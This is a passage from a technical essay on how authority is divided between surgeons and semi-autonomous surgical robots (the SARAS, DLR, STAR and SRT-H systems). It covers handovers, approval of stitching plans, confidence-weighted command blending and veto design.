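The chart's content came from medical literature and interviews with surgeons. *Requirements for surgical actions*, a SARAS project document, adds a risk analysis of the operations. It also reports that, after preliminary tests on the robots and an artificial pelvis, the team and its surgeons switched to a different route to the prostate because it left more room to work.

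Falezza and colleagues describe two ways of writing the procedure. In the first, surgeons describe the operation as they know it, and engineers then build the observers it requires. Surgeons may then specify events that no sensor can detect, or no sensor small enough for a keyhole incision. In the second, surgeons compose the procedure from existing observers, but engineers may have overlooked events that matter medically and leave no obvious trace in the data. Falezza and colleagues propose putting a specialised bioengineer between the two groups. A contract would face the same choice for every guard, because a guard works only if its condition can be measured.

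Three surgeons with experience of robotic prostate removal tried the 2021 system on the artificial pelvis, which had silicone organs in a fat-like foam. They trained for about twenty minutes on the voice commands, the screen and how the software detects the catheter. Together they did 38 runs: 10 of pushing the bladder aside, 14 of dividing the bladder neck and 14 of the final stitching phase. This is a fair test of whether surgeons can work with such a chart at all, but the runs are too few to establish reliability, since a robot that failed in one run out of ten would still have a 23% chance of completing 14 runs without a failure.

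### DLR: three levels and one guiding tube

With the DLR controller, by contrast, the surgeon and the software take turns moving the same instrument. Hagmann, Hellings-Kuss and colleagues describe it in *Continuous Transitions between Levels of Autonomy based on Virtual Fixtures* (2024) and use levels 0 to 2 of the usual scale: free teleoperation, guided teleoperation and autonomous motion. The controller extends the group's earlier training system, which offered guidance but no autonomous motion (*A Digital Twin Approach for Contextual Assistance for Surgeons*, 2021).

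The surgeon's hand controller has motors that let it push back against the surgeon's hand. For each task, the software computes a curve from the instrument to its target and surrounds it with an invisible tube. Each of the three levels is a different setting of this tube.

| Level | Radius of the tube | Push along the curve | What the surgeon feels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Adapts so that the instrument is always inside | None | Free movement |
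| 1 | Set by the surgeon's choice of support; 1 to 10 mm in the tests | None | Free movement inside the tube, springy resistance at its wall |
| 2 | Zero | 2 newtons in the tests | The controller moves by itself, but yields to the hand |

The software switches levels by changing these numbers gradually. To go from level 1 to level 2, it narrows the tube to zero width and then begins to push. To go back, it reduces the push to zero and widens the tube again. At level 0, it keeps adjusting the tube around the instrument so that guidance can start from wherever the instrument is.

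At level 2 the surgeon retains some authority over speed. The software moves an imaginary point along the curve, and a virtual spring makes the instrument follow it. The point obeys the equation

*M · acceleration + D · speed = push + force from the hand*

with a tiny mass *M* of 0.01 kg and a damping *D* of 10 newton-seconds per metre. At a steady speed the acceleration is zero, so the speed is proportional to the total force. If friction is ignored, a surgeon who resists the 2-newton push with 1 newton halves the speed, and one who resists with 2 newtons stops the robot. The same arithmetic applies to no-go boundaries. When Hagmann and colleagues placed a virtual wall across the curve in a simulation, the instrument slowed on contact and came to rest where the wall's resistance balanced the push.

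Holding the robot back in this way restrains it only while the hand resists. When the hand relaxes, the force driving the robot is still present, so it resumes moving along the same curve. A veto therefore needs a separate command, as it does when the pedal is released.

Only the surgeon selects the level. In each cycle the software determines two things independently: which step of the task the robot has reached, from its sensors, and which level the surgeon has chosen. The pair determines the settings. In general, the surgeon has to acknowledge every change of level, upward or downward. This prevents surprises, and it differs from some earlier designs that Hagmann and colleagues list, including one in which the robot itself allocates authority. (Others blend the two sets of commands by weight, as the suturing robot STAR does.)

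Requiring acknowledgement also has a drawback, though, when the change is to a lower level of autonomy. Suppose the camera loses the target while the robot is moving at level 2. If the robot had to keep its level until the surgeon responded, it would go on following a curve that might no longer lead to the right place. A contract can split the change into two steps. The software can remove the push immediately, without anyone's consent, because this only stops the motion. The surgeon's acknowledgement can then determine who moves the instrument next.

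In both training tasks on the real robot, the surgeon controlled the opening and closing of the gripper at every level. In the first task, the instrument moved a ring from one peg to another, with switches between levels along the way. In the second, it placed a row of stitches at level 2 with a suturing device that drives the needle when its jaws close. The software moved the device to each point, and the surgeon closed the jaws to make the stitch. This division suits surgery because an instrument in the wrong position can usually be moved back, but a stitch or a cut is harder to undo.

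There is no user study of the DLR system yet. Hagmann and colleagues tested technical feasibility, with curves and task steps that an expert had designed by hand, and they announced a study with clinicians as future work. Their plots show that the instrument moves smoothly through a switch, but not whether a surgeon always knows which level is active. *An Open-Source ROS 2 Framework for Shared Control in Surgical Teleoperation* (2026) describes an experiment on a da Vinci research robot that compares two forms of haptic guidance with manual control. The experiment counts contacts with a wire and measures time, mental workload and the user's sense of being in control. These measures are relevant to a contract, but the experiment compares whole modes, and a contract also needs measurements of the seconds around a change of mode.

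### When the hand and the instrument no longer match

During an autonomous motion, the instrument may move while the surgeon's hand controller stays still. Suppose the robot moves the tip 30 mm to the right and the surgeon then takes over. If the instrument resumes copying the controller's position, the tip moves 30 mm back to the left, through whatever is in the way, even though the surgeon's hand hasn't moved.

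How violent the jump is depends on the coupling. Ferraguti, Preda and colleagues (2015), in *An Energy Tank-Based Interactive Control Architecture for Autonomous and Teleoperated Robotic Surgery*, analyse a common type that behaves like a spring between controller and instrument. In their experiment, a robot inserted a needle into an artificial abdomen, the team simulated a missed target, and the system switched to manual control so that the user could withdraw the needle and insert it again. At that moment the controller and the needle were out of line by about 6, 19 and 77 mm in the three directions, or 80 mm in all. The spring had a stiffness of 50 newtons per metre, so an immediate connection would have pulled on the needle with

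*50 N/m × 0.08 m = 4 N.*

The forces the robot measured while pushing the needle into the phantom stayed below 2.5 newtons, so the handover would have disturbed the needle more than the insertion did.

One solution is to drive the hand controller to the matching position before connecting it to the instrument. The surgeon then has to wait, possibly in an emergency, and the system may become unstable if the surgeon grabs the controller too early. Another solution is to keep the mismatch constant, so that the instrument copies the hand's movements from its own starting position. The surgeon then gets control immediately and without jerks. Ferraguti and colleagues object that the surgeon has to correct for the offset mentally and receives misleading force feedback. This objection seems too strong for position alone, since da Vinci surgeons create such offsets whenever they press the clutch and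 move their hands. It is more convincing for orientation, because a wrist turned differently from the instrument makes every movement confusing.

Their own remedy starts with the full offset and shrinks it to zero. Let *x* be the position of the hand controller, *y* that of the instrument, and *l(t)* an allowance that equals the offset at the moment of the switch. Leaving out damping, the forces are

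*force on the controller = −K · (x − y − l(t))*

*force on the instrument = α · K · (x − y − l(t)).*

At the switch, *x − y* equals *l*, so both forces are zero and nothing jumps. As *l(t)* shrinks, the controller gently draws the surgeon's hand towards the instrument. Meanwhile, the factor α prevents the instrument from being drawn towards the hand. It is the product of two weights, one for the remaining distance and one for the remaining allowance. Each weight is 0 above 10 mm and 1 below 5 mm, with a smooth curve in between. When both the distance and the allowance are 7.5 mm, each weight is one half, so the instrument receives a quarter of the normal force. Once α reaches 1, it stays there and the surgeon has full control.

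In the experiment, the needle remained still until the controller was within 10 mm of it, and the alignment apparently took about two seconds. A contract needs to treat this interval as a separate state, in which the robot has given up the task and the surgeon is the designated holder of control, but nobody can yet move the instrument. It also needs to set a maximum duration for this state and specify what happens if the alignment fails.

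The handover also needs a check that someone is at the controller. The force on the controller pulls it into alignment whether or not anyone is holding it, so the handover could be completed with nobody there. This gap is more serious here than on the DLR system, where the surgeon chooses when to switch, because in this experiment the software started the switch when it detected the missed target. A presence sensor like the one in the da Vinci's viewer would close the gap.

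The shrinking allowance can also make the robot oscillate, because changing the length of a spring under load adds energy. Ferraguti and colleagues therefore give the controller and the instrument an "energy tank" each, a software variable that tracks available energy. Damping fills the tank, and any force that adds energy to the system drains it. They prove that the system's total energy can then grow no faster than the surgeon's hand and the patient's tissue supply it. If a tank falls to its minimum, 1 joule in the experiment, the software sets the coupling force to zero. The system remains stable, but the surgeon loses the connection to the instrument. Both tanks stayed above 14 joules throughout the test, but a contract that guaranteed stability would still have to list this loss of control as a failure mode, with an alarm.

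*Two-Layer-Based Multiarms Bilateral Teleoperation Architecture* (Minelli, Piccinelli and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to robots with several arms that share one tank. Hagmann and colleagues credit the method's conference version, *A two-layer approach for shared control in semi-autonomous robotic surgery* (2015), with a fast and stable switch from level 2 to level 0. Their own design largely avoids the problem, because at level 2 the guiding forces act through the hand controller, which moves with the instrument. The controller and instrument should therefore still match when the surgeon takes over, unless something blocks the controller.

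### What the observers can get wrong

A state machine's guarantees, like the milling robot's, depend on sensor readings, and an observer can be wrong even when those readings are accurate.

The Verona trigger for taking the catheter is a good example. In a run that Falezza and colleagues analyse, the catheter's speed was above the upper threshold at 28.01 seconds and had dropped almost to zero by 28.61 seconds. The software interpreted this as the surgeon having finished pulling the catheter out and offering it to the robot. But a surgeon who pulls, meets resistance and pauses to look would produce the same curve, and the observer would infer the wrong intention from a correct speed measurement. The force threshold has a similar weakness, since a grasper that has caught a fold of tissue along with the catheter also registers a tug.

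Errors accumulate over a sequence. If a grasp depends on seven triggers, each right 99 times out of 100, and the errors are independent, the chance that all seven are right is 0.99⁷, or about 93%. Roughly one grasp in fifteen would therefore include a wrong transition, even if the chart itself had no errors.

Vision is the hardest part. The 2020 version found the catheter by comparing the image with a stored template, then tracked it from frame to frame. To reduce errors, the software searched only the area around the surgeon's instrument. A depth camera mounted on the da Vinci's camera arm measured the distance to the catheter, but it is about 9 cm wide and could not enter a patient through a keyhole incision. The phantom also contained no blood or smoke. *At the cutting edge*, a 2025 review of autonomous surgery, treats perception as the key to higher levels of autonomy. The DLR experiments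 also depended on vision, because a camera-based tracker supplied the position of the training pad. If that position were 5 mm off, level 2 would take the instrument to the wrong place, and a narrow tube at level 1 would resist a surgeon who tried to correct the error.

Learned observers can adapt better than fixed thresholds. In *A First Evaluation of a Multi-Modal Learning System* (De Rossi, Minelli and colleagues, 2021), the SARAS team trained a neural network on surgeons performing a task together, because the timing of actions varies so much from one person to the next. The network recognises which action is under way and uses this to decide when the robot should begin the next one. A fixed supervisory controller still determines which actions may follow which, and a separate layer limits the arm's speed. If the network makes a mistake, a permitted step may start too early or too late,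 but the robot can't take a step that the controller forbids. The lack of a timing guarantee matters in surgery, because closing a grasper two seconds early may mean closing it on the surgeon's instrument.

Contract writers can limit the damage from observer errors by distinguishing missed detections from false ones. When a trigger starts a motion, a missed detection delays the task by a few seconds, while a false one sends an instrument towards tissue. The guard should therefore be strict, and before any step that is hard to reverse it should also require a word or a pedal press from the surgeon. For triggers that stop a motion, a missed detection is the worse error. The 2020 controller has a separate trigger for "catheter tracking is lost", which interrupts the approach and returns the machine to an earlier state. False alarms from such triggers are tolerable if they are rare enough that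 surgeons don't start to ignore them.

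## STAR: approving a plan and weighting two controllers

The Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR) stitched the intestines of living pigs under human supervision in a trial published in 2016, and again through keyhole incisions in a trial published in 2022. Its engineers tried two ways of dividing authority between the operator and the robot. In the stitching trials, the operator approved a plan and the robot carried it out, so only one of them controlled the motion at a time. In a 2018 cutting experiment, the operator and the software steered the same tool simultaneously, and a computed weight determined how much each contributed.

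### One stitching cycle

The task is *anastomosis*, the joining of two cut ends of bowel so that nothing leaks. Saeidi, Opfermann and colleagues (2022), in *Autonomous Robotic Laparoscopic Surgery for Intestinal Anastomosis*, describe a robot with a motorised suturing tool on one arm and cameras on another. A surgeon cuts the bowel and hangs the two ends together on threads that pass through the abdominal wall. The team then marks the corners of the tissue with dots that glow in near-infrared light, which the camera can see through blood. From there the work runs in a cycle:

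1. The operator requests a plan. A neural network follows the markers until the tissue comes to rest between breaths, and the camera then builds a three-dimensional model of it.
2. The software plans stitches 3 mm apart, in one version with even spacing and in another with additional stitches at the corners. It warns the operator if the tool is likely to hit tissue.
3. The operator selects and approves a version.
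4. The robot brings the tool to the planned point during a pause in breathing and fires the needle during the next one. The needle needs 0.5 seconds, and the tissue stays still for about 1.1.
5. A human assistant clears the loose thread, and the robot pulls the stitch tight.
6. The camera records the markers again. If any of them has moved by more than 3 mm, the software recommends a new plan. Otherwise it suggests keeping the old one, and the operator lets it continue to the next stitch.

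If a stitch misses one of the two tissue layers, the operator interrupts the robot, shifts the tool by a few millimetres with on-screen controls and repeats the stitch. The operator then restarts the autonomous mode, and the rest of the plan stays approved.

That was the procedure on artificial bowel. In live pigs, the operator also adjusted the robot's position before the first stitch and approved the firing of the needle. The pig operations averaged three plans and about 21 stitches, so each plan approval covered roughly seven stitches, while each needle approval covered half a second of irreversible motion. A contract for stitching probably needs both approvals, because an operator approving a plan cannot yet know whether the needle will catch tissue on the seventh stitch.

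### How often a human had to correct the robot

The 2016 operations were open surgery, with the bowel held in a fixture outside the body and the operator monitoring every sub-step. Medical News Today reported that the engineers compared STAR with hand sewing, keyhole surgery and the da Vinci on dead tissue, and also operated on live pigs. According to In Compliance Magazine, all the pigs survived and the results were measurably better than a control. Saeidi and colleagues later reported that the robot had completed only 57.8% of the stitches without an adjustment.

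For the 2022 trial, the researchers repeated the comparison on artificial bowel that moved as if the patient were breathing. They also loosened and tightened the supporting threads three times per sample to deform the tissue. Four surgeons each sewed one sample by hand with keyhole instruments and one with a da Vinci. In the pig trial, STAR operated on four animals, and a surgeon sewed a single control by hand.

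| | Operations | Stitches | Extra attempts per stitch | Mean time (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial bowel, STAR | 5 | 118 | 0.17 | 55 |
| Artificial bowel, da Vinci | 4 | 139 | 0.44 | 32 |
| Artificial bowel, keyhole by hand | 4 | 111 | 1.03 | 51 |
| Live pig, STAR | 4 | 86 | 0.34 | 62 |
| Live pig, keyhole by hand | 1 | 21 | 0.43 | 26 |

A surgeon's extra attempt is counted when the needle is inserted and withdrawn again, whereas STAR's is counted when a human intervenes and takes the tool from the software. On artificial bowel there were 20 interventions in 118 stitches, so STAR placed 83% correctly at the first attempt, which Saeidi and colleagues compare with 57.8% in 2016. In live pigs there were 29 interventions in 86 stitches, which lowered the first-attempt rate to 66%. Interventions ranged from 4 in 24 stitches in one animal to 11 in 24 in another. Over the four operations,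 the operator had to step in about once every eight or nine minutes, which is often enough to keep someone alert but too often for the operator to leave the screen.

On artificial bowel, STAR's stitches were more evenly spaced, with spacing that varied by 26% of its average, against 41% for the da Vinci and 45% for hand sewing. The benefit to the animals is less clear. After a week of healing, two of STAR's joins held the maximum test pressure of 1.2 pounds per square inch, as the control did, but the other two gave way at 0.23 and 0.12. Saeidi and colleagues conclude that the robot could match expert surgeons on leaks, but four animals and one control are limited evidence for that.

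STAR also took about 23 minutes longer than the da Vinci on artificial bowel, and almost 20 of those minutes went to supervision (replanning, approvals and corrections). A manufacturer would be under pressure to cut that time, and the easiest way would be to make each approval cover more.

### When an approval expires

In step 6, STAR tests whether the approved plan still fits the tissue. Let *x₀* be a marker's position when stitching starts and *xₖ* its position after stitch *k*. The software recommends a new plan if, for any marker,

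*distance between xₖ and x₀ > 3 mm.*

Comparing each image with the first one, rather than the previous one, is a good choice because it detects gradual drift. If tissue shifts by 1 mm per stitch, its total displacement exceeds the limit at the fourth stitch, but the displacement between successive images never does.

The limit is 3 mm because a shift of that size is more than half the width of the tool's jaw, and beyond it a planned stitch may miss. But the test covers only one source of error, so the plan can become unusable even when the markers haven't moved. When the operator corrected the robot in the pigs, the average correction was 3.9 mm and the largest was 8.2 mm. Some of that error came from the supporting threads pulling the tissue, and some from the tool bending against the keyhole port or the tissue swelling until it no longer fitted in the jaw.

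The reference image also comes slightly late. The software computes the plan from the three-dimensional model, but the camera records *x₀* only after the operator approves the plan, so any movement while the operator is deciding becomes part of the baseline. A contract should measure movement from the scan on which the plan is based, because that scan shows the tissue the operator approved. Markers at the corners may also miss a fold in the middle of the seam, and a check between stitches cannot detect movement during a stitch. The needle approval in the pig trial partly addresses these problems, since a person looks at the tissue just before the needle fires. Saeidi and colleagues wanted to replace this visual check with a sensor at the tool tip that detects whether both layers are in the jaw. In a contract, the sensor check would be a guard on a single irreversible step.

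As described, the 3 mm test only produces advice. In a contract, the approval itself should lapse, so the robot has no permission to place another stitch until someone approves a new plan. The robot can wait safely with the tool withdrawn, as long as the last stitch is tight.

Not every movement has to cancel the plan, however. *Semi-autonomous Robotic Anastomoses of Vaginal Cuffs* (Kam, Saeidi and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier project that used STAR to close the top of the vagina, as surgeons do after removing the uterus. To account for deformation during stitching, the software used *non-rigid registration*, which bends an earlier model of the tissue to fit its present shape. On synthetic tissue, the robot's spacing was 2.6 times as consistent as a surgeon's. If planned stitches can move with the tissue, the surgeon has approved a pattern, such as "every 3 mm along this edge",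 rather than a set of points in space. That approval lasts longer but is harder to judge, because the surgeon has to trust the software to find the same edge again. A reasonable contract would set two limits on movement, like the graded response in the bone-tracking patent. The software could shift the stitches by itself up to the lower limit, and the approval would end beyond the higher one.

Some changes can't be measured as a distance. If the bowel turns dark because its blood supply is failing, the plan may be wrong even if every stitch is in the right place. Only the surgeon can withdraw approval in that case, so the contract must let the surgeon do so at any time, without waiting for step 6.

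### Mixing two commands

In *A Confidence-Based Shared Control Strategy for the Smart Tissue Autonomous Robot (STAR)* (2018), Saeidi and other members of the group gave up the idea that either party should have the tool to itself. The operator and the software each produce a command continuously, and the tool follows a weighted sum:

*u = a · u_surgeon + (1 − a) · u_robot.*

Here *u* is the command that reaches the tool, for example a velocity, and *a* is the surgeon's weight, which ranges from 0 (the robot works alone) to 1 (plain teleoperation). To set the weight, the engineers measured how accurately the human and the robot each followed a line, built a model of confidence for each from the results, and used an *allocation function* to turn the two confidences into a weight. The group's patent, *Confidence-Based Robotically-Assisted Surgery System* (2021), also describes computing the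 allocation from models of manual and automated error.

A simple allocation function, chosen here for easy arithmetic, weights each party by the other's expected error:

*a = robot's error / (robot's error + surgeon's error).*

Suppose the surgeon's expected error is 2 mm everywhere. The robot's is 1 mm where it can see the line, and 6 mm where blood covers it. On the clear stretch *a* is 1/3, and under the blood it is 6/8, or 3/4. Now let the surgeon steer to the left at 2 mm a second while the robot steers to the right at 1 mm a second. With left as positive, the tool's sideways speed is

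*clear line: 1/3 × 2 − 2/3 × 1 = 0 mm/s*

*under blood: 3/4 × 2 − 1/4 × 1 = 1.25 mm/s.*

On the clear line the tool goes straight ahead, and under the blood it mostly follows the surgeon.

The experiment had the same structure. The robot cut a flat pattern in samples of pig fat with an electric cutting tool, and blood hid part of the pattern. Compared with purely manual control, blended control improved cutting accuracy by 6.4% and reduced the operator's work time to 44%. The accuracy gain is modest, but the most important result for blending is that the operator did much less work without any loss of accuracy. Unlike living tissue, however, the samples did not bleed or move with breathing, and the engineers had built in and modelled the robot's main difficulty beforehand.

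### Why blend at all

Averaging the surgeon's and the robot's commands can produce a better command than either would alone. If each has a typical error of 1 mm, and the errors are unrelated, the average has a typical error of about 0.7 mm. A rule that always gives the tool to the better of the two cannot reduce the error this way.

Blending also avoids the jolt of an abrupt handover, like the one that threatened Ferraguti and colleagues' needle, because a gradually changing weight spreads any difference between the two commands over time. *A human activity-aware shared control solution for medical human–robot interaction* adjusts a weight function to smooth the change between moving a surgical robot by hand and teleoperating it. A surgeon whose hand is already on the controls and whose commands already count also has less to do to take over than one who has been watching a screen. Blending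 also suits confidence that falls gradually, as it does when blood spreads over a line. A system that can only switch needs a threshold, and may switch back and forth when confidence is near it.

The argument about averages holds only if the surgeon and robot have the same aim. If the surgeon wants to pass a blood vessel on the left and the robot has planned to pass it on the right, an equal blend of their commands goes through the vessel. Blending therefore suits a task such as following a visible line, where surgeon and robot differ only in precision, but it is dangerous where they may have different aims.

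### A stop command that gets diluted

Suppose the robot is cutting along the clear stretch at 6 mm a second, with *a* = 1/3, and the surgeon sees something wrong and stops moving. The surgeon's command is now zero, but the tool's speed is

*1/3 × 0 + 2/3 × 6 = 4 mm/s.*

To hold the tool still, the surgeon would have to pull back at 12 mm a second. In general, the surgeon must move against the robot at (1 − *a*)/*a* times its speed, which is nine times at *a* = 0.1. Fracczak, Szaniewski and Podsedkowski (2019) raise this objection to mixing by weight in *Share control of surgery robot master manipulator guiding tool*. They argue that in an emergency such as damage to an artery, the surgeon must make a large, fast correction while also compensating for the robot's movement. They are criticising a system whose weights stay fixed during the operation. Confidence-based weights do change, but in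 response to what the confidence model measures. If the robot detects the line perfectly and the danger is a vessel underneath it, the robot's confidence and weight both stay high.

Axel Krieger, who led the research, told the University of Maryland's Fischell Institute in *Tag-team Robot Surgery* that the method is a kind of tag team in which the human always remains in ultimate control. The formula alone doesn't guarantee that control, which also requires a veto that acts outside the formula and forces the robot's share to zero, whatever the confidence model computes.

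Even then, a veto is safer if it first sets the whole command to zero and gives the surgeon the tool only once the hand has come to rest. If the surgeon is pulling back at 12 mm a second to hold the tool still, and the veto suddenly gives the surgeon full control by setting *a* to 1, the tool jumps backwards at 12 mm a second. The veto should also bypass the gradual weighting that makes ordinary transitions smooth. If the robot's share shrank evenly from 2/3 to zero over half a second, the tool would travel another millimetre on the robot's command. With an electric cutting tool, the veto also has to switch off the current, because a stationary tip that rests on tissue keeps burning it while the current is on.

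Between 0 and 1, nobody has sole authority over the motion, so the rule that each part of it has exactly one holder fails. A contract writer could respond in several ways:

- Make blending a state of its own, with two contributors and one named surgeon who can end it. The log then has to record the weight at every moment, because "the surgeon was in control" could mean a share of 90% or of 10%.
- Keep *a* at one half or more. The surgeon can then always cancel the robot's motion with an opposing movement no faster than the robot's own.
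- Divide the motion by direction. The robot might have the sideways correction and the surgeon the advance along the line, with a weight of 0 or 1 for each.

Fracczak and colleagues' own design, on a Polish heart-surgery robot called Robin Heart, comes close to the third. As in DLR's guided teleoperation, the software pushes only on the surgeon's hand, so the tool stops when the hand does. The force acts at right angles to the planned path and cannot exceed a limit that the surgeon sets beforehand, which was 7 newtons in their experiments. The surgeon therefore has to perform the whole movement. This design is much easier to write into a contract, but it could hardly have cut the operator's work time by more than half.

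### What STAR's group and others did next

The group later used confidence to predict whether the robot would succeed and to suggest manual help when it probably would not (Kam, Saeidi and colleagues, 2021, *A Confidence-Based Supervised-Autonomous Control Strategy for Robotic Vaginal Cuff Closure*). Confidence then acts as a guard on a handover instead of a weight, and each stitch has a single holder again. *Autonomous System for Vaginal Cuff Closure* (Kam, Wei and colleagues, 2023) tracked the tissue without glowing markers and planned stitches to minimise collisions between tool and tissue. Saeidi and colleagues had wanted to drop the markers because regulators are unlikely to approve them easily for long-term implantation. Without them, however, the test for an expired approval depends on landmarks that software has to recognise in an ordinary image.

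Engineers still use confidence to share control in other systems. *Confidence-based Intent Prediction for Teleoperation in Bimanual Robotic Suturing* (Hu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that assists a surgeon who sews with two robotic arms by predicting both the next step of the task and the motion itself. If the system estimates the surgeon's intention correctly, this addresses the problem of averaging two different intentions.

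Plan approval has become the more common proposal. *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) recommends it for robots that steer catheters through blood vessels. The system proposes a plan for one subtask, the clinician reviews and approves it, and the robot executes it under close supervision. If the specialist is in another hospital, the robot should also be able to pause when it detects a fault.

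Newer software makes it less obvious what a surgeon would approve. *ArthroCut* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) adapted a large vision-language model to cut bone for knee replacements. The model receives the planned cutting planes but generates the commands to move, align and cut as it goes. A filter blocks any cut that does not follow a valid alignment. On a bench model of the knee, the system averaged 86% success over six cuts in seven trials. A surgeon could approve the planes beforehand, but not the path, which does not exist yet. SRT-H, a later system from Krieger's laboratory that learned surgical steps from recorded demonstrations, also has no path to approve beforehand.

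## SRT-H: correcting a learned policy in words

One of the two neural networks in the Hierarchical Surgical Robot Transformer (SRT-H) directs the other in short English phrases. A surgeon might approve or change these instructions, though the system has no path for a surgeon to approve. Kim, Chen and colleagues (2025) report in *SRT-H* that the system clipped and cut the two tubes attached to the gallbladder on eight pig organs without anyone steering it.

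To remove a gallbladder, a surgeon clips and cuts two tubes, the cystic duct, which carries bile, and the cystic artery, which supplies blood. The surgeon usually places two clips near the bottom of each tube and one near the top, then cuts between the lower and upper clips. Earlier robots followed rules or plans that engineers could read, but SRT-H follows a *learned policy*, a function from camera images to movements that a network has learned from examples.

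### Two networks and a phrase between them

The high-level policy chooses the next step. According to *Robot Surgeon Cuts and Clips*, a summary from the education company DeepLearning.AI, every three seconds it processes the five latest images from the endoscope, the camera inside the body. It then produces three outputs:

- a task instruction, such as "place second clip on left tube";
- a corrective instruction, such as "move right arm to the right", from 18 classes of motion;
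- a flag, which is true if the robot needs a correction.

If the flag is true, the software passes the corrective instruction to the low-level policy. Otherwise it passes the task instruction. The low-level policy combines that instruction with images from the endoscope and two small cameras on the instruments, and generates about two seconds of motion.

Both policies learned by imitation. *ImitateCholec* (Hansen, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes the data, which consist of about 18,300 demonstrations on 34 pig gallbladders, or some 20 hours of recordings. Two research assistants, trained by a surgical resident, teleoperated a research version of the da Vinci. One of them recorded 94% of the demonstrations, so SRT-H largely imitates one person who is not a surgeon. In 5,155 recordings, the assistant deliberately started with the instruments in a bad position, as if a grasp had missed, and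 then showed how to recover. The engineers set the flag to true for these recordings and false for the rest.

To get many demonstrations from each organ, the assistants mostly used clips that did not lock, and stopped the scissors before they closed. Software then added a simulated closing movement to the recordings of cuts, so most of the cutting examples seem to end in a movement that no human made. That is a reason to keep the decision to close the scissors outside the policy, behind its own guard.

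### Eight gallbladders

The procedure has 17 steps: one grasp, six clips, two cuts and eight returns to the starting position. SRT-H completed all 17 on eight gallbladders that were not in its training data. It made mistakes and corrected them itself. Videos on the project's page, *SRT-H* (2025), show the clip applier heading for both tubes at once, the same tool overshooting its target, and the grasper missing the gallbladder.

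As with the Verona runs, eight successes are too few to establish reliability, because a robot that failed one time in ten would still have a 43% chance of completing eight in a row.

The high-level policy chose the right task instruction 97% of the time, the right value of the flag 95% of the time and the right correction 70% of the time. It makes 100 decisions in five minutes, so if the 97% figure holds during an operation, about three task instructions would be wrong in that time. Some of these may be harmless disagreements about when one step ends and the next begins, and the robot can recover from most of the others because it decides again three seconds later. But eight of the 17 steps end in either a cut, which the robot cannot undo, or a locked clip, which is hard to remove.

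In a preliminary comparison with an expert surgeon, SRT-H moved its instruments a shorter distance and more smoothly but took almost 41% longer. The engineers had modified the instruments to mimic clipping and cutting without doing either, so that the surgeon and robot could work on the same tissue.

"Without human intervention" here means that nobody corrected the robot's movements. People still loaded the clips and exchanged the clip applier for scissors, and the robot paused automatically for them to do so. The order of the steps implies seven pauses per gallbladder. In the demonstrations, before each pause, the tool returns to its starting position and the grasper stops pulling on the gallbladder to spare the tissue. This position is a good safe state, and a contract could also use the pauses for approvals while adding little time, because the surgeon can inspect one clip while the assistant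 loads the next.

### Advice, command or veto?

People can also correct SRT-H by speaking to it. The Robot Report gives the examples "grab the gallbladder head" and "move the left arm a bit to the left", and *Experimental surgery performed by AI-driven surgical robot* (Krywko, 2025) adds "put the clip a bit higher". A spoken phrase can replace the high-level policy's instruction. The surgeon then has authority over what the robot attempts, while the low-level policy still determines the movement.

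All three phrases are imperatives, so you can't tell from the grammar how binding each one is. A contract has to specify the role of each kind of phrase.

| Spoken words | Role | What the software may do |
|---|---|---|
| "Put the clip a bit higher" | Advice | Adjust the target within the approved step, or keep it and report why |
| "Grab the gallbladder head" | Command | Start the step if its guards hold; otherwise wait and name the guard that failed |
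| "Stop" | Veto | Stop |

Small spatial corrections are best treated as advice, because "a bit" doesn't specify a distance and "left" depends on the point of view. The software has to infer both and may get them wrong. For the same reason, a spoken phrase alone should not be enough to close a clip or a pair of scissors. The surgeon could speak to position the tool and press a pedal to close it.

The contract also has to specify how long an instruction lasts. If the high-level policy makes a new decision three seconds after the surgeon moves the arm left, it may send the arm back. One remedy is to keep the surgeon's instruction in force until the robot has carried it out or the surgeon cancels it. The robot would then wait for permission before the high-level policy resumed control.

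A veto can't go through either policy. The low-level policy turns any text it receives into motion, even text unlike anything in its training data, so it would respond to "stop" with a movement. The 70% figure for corrections measures how often the high-level policy picks the right correction from images, not how well the system interprets speech. If a new instruction takes effect only at the next three-second decision, the scissors could also close after a surgeon says "stop".

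The stop therefore needs its own path to the arms, such as a latched button that blocks all motion commands whatever the networks output. A small, separate recogniser that detects only the word "stop" could trigger the same block, which could help someone at the bedside whose hands are full. It would sometimes miss the word in a noisy room, so it could supplement the button but not replace it.

### An AI copilot with half a contract

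Some developers have begun to write down how a surgeon and a learned model should divide the work. *How can reasoning capability empower the AI copilot robot in endoscopic surgery* (Wang, Bai and Ren, 2026) proposes an assistant for endoscopic operations, such as peeling an early tumour off the wall of the gut. The assistant would use vision-language-action models, which turn images and text into movements. The paper places it at levels 2 to 3 and allocates the IEC's four functions as follows.

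| Function | Model | Surgeon |
|---|---|---|
| Generate | Works out motion goals and how the instruments should cooperate | States the intent, for example that the forceps should pull a flap of tissue aside |
| Select | Makes limited low-level choices inside a pre-approved safety envelope | Chooses the task |
| Execute | Performs bounded manoeuvres under explicit safety constraints | Can override immediately at any time |
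| Monitor | Tracks tissue, tools and uncertainty | Supervises, with ultimate authority |

This is more precise than most descriptions of surgical AI. Dividing *select* is especially useful because it lets the model choose an angle of pull but not decide to start cutting.

The allocation is still only part of a contract. It requires "immediate" override but sets no time limit and names no device for it. It also doesn't specify whether the forceps should hold or release the flap afterwards, or how uncertain the model must be before it hands over control. The safety envelope needs prior approval, but the allocation doesn't define who gives that approval or when it expires.

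If one model both generates the movement and monitors the tissue, a single misreading of the image can corrupt both the action and the check on it. ROBODOC's engineers avoided a similar problem by keeping the safety volume separate from the cutting paths. A copilot could have a second monitor with its own sensor, or at least a simple limit on force and position that does not depend on the model.

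Wang and colleagues want the models to respond in under a second, and they warn that shrinking a model to make it faster may make its reasoning less reliable. They also suggest displaying the model's detailed reasoning when its confidence is low. That could help during a planned pause, but a surgeon facing sudden bleeding has no time to read it, so in that case the robot should stop or hold before explaining.

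### Guards that the policy cannot skip

A learned policy can get the order of a task wrong even when each movement looks competent. *Supervised Mixture-of-Experts for Surgical Grasping and Retraction* (Mazza, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested this on a robot that holds the bowel for a surgeon. The surgeon points to a segment with an instrument, and the robot grasps it. The robot should hold still until the surgeon has grasped the other end, then pull the bowel straight and keep it under tension. Pointing gives a location more directly than a phrase like "a bit to the left".

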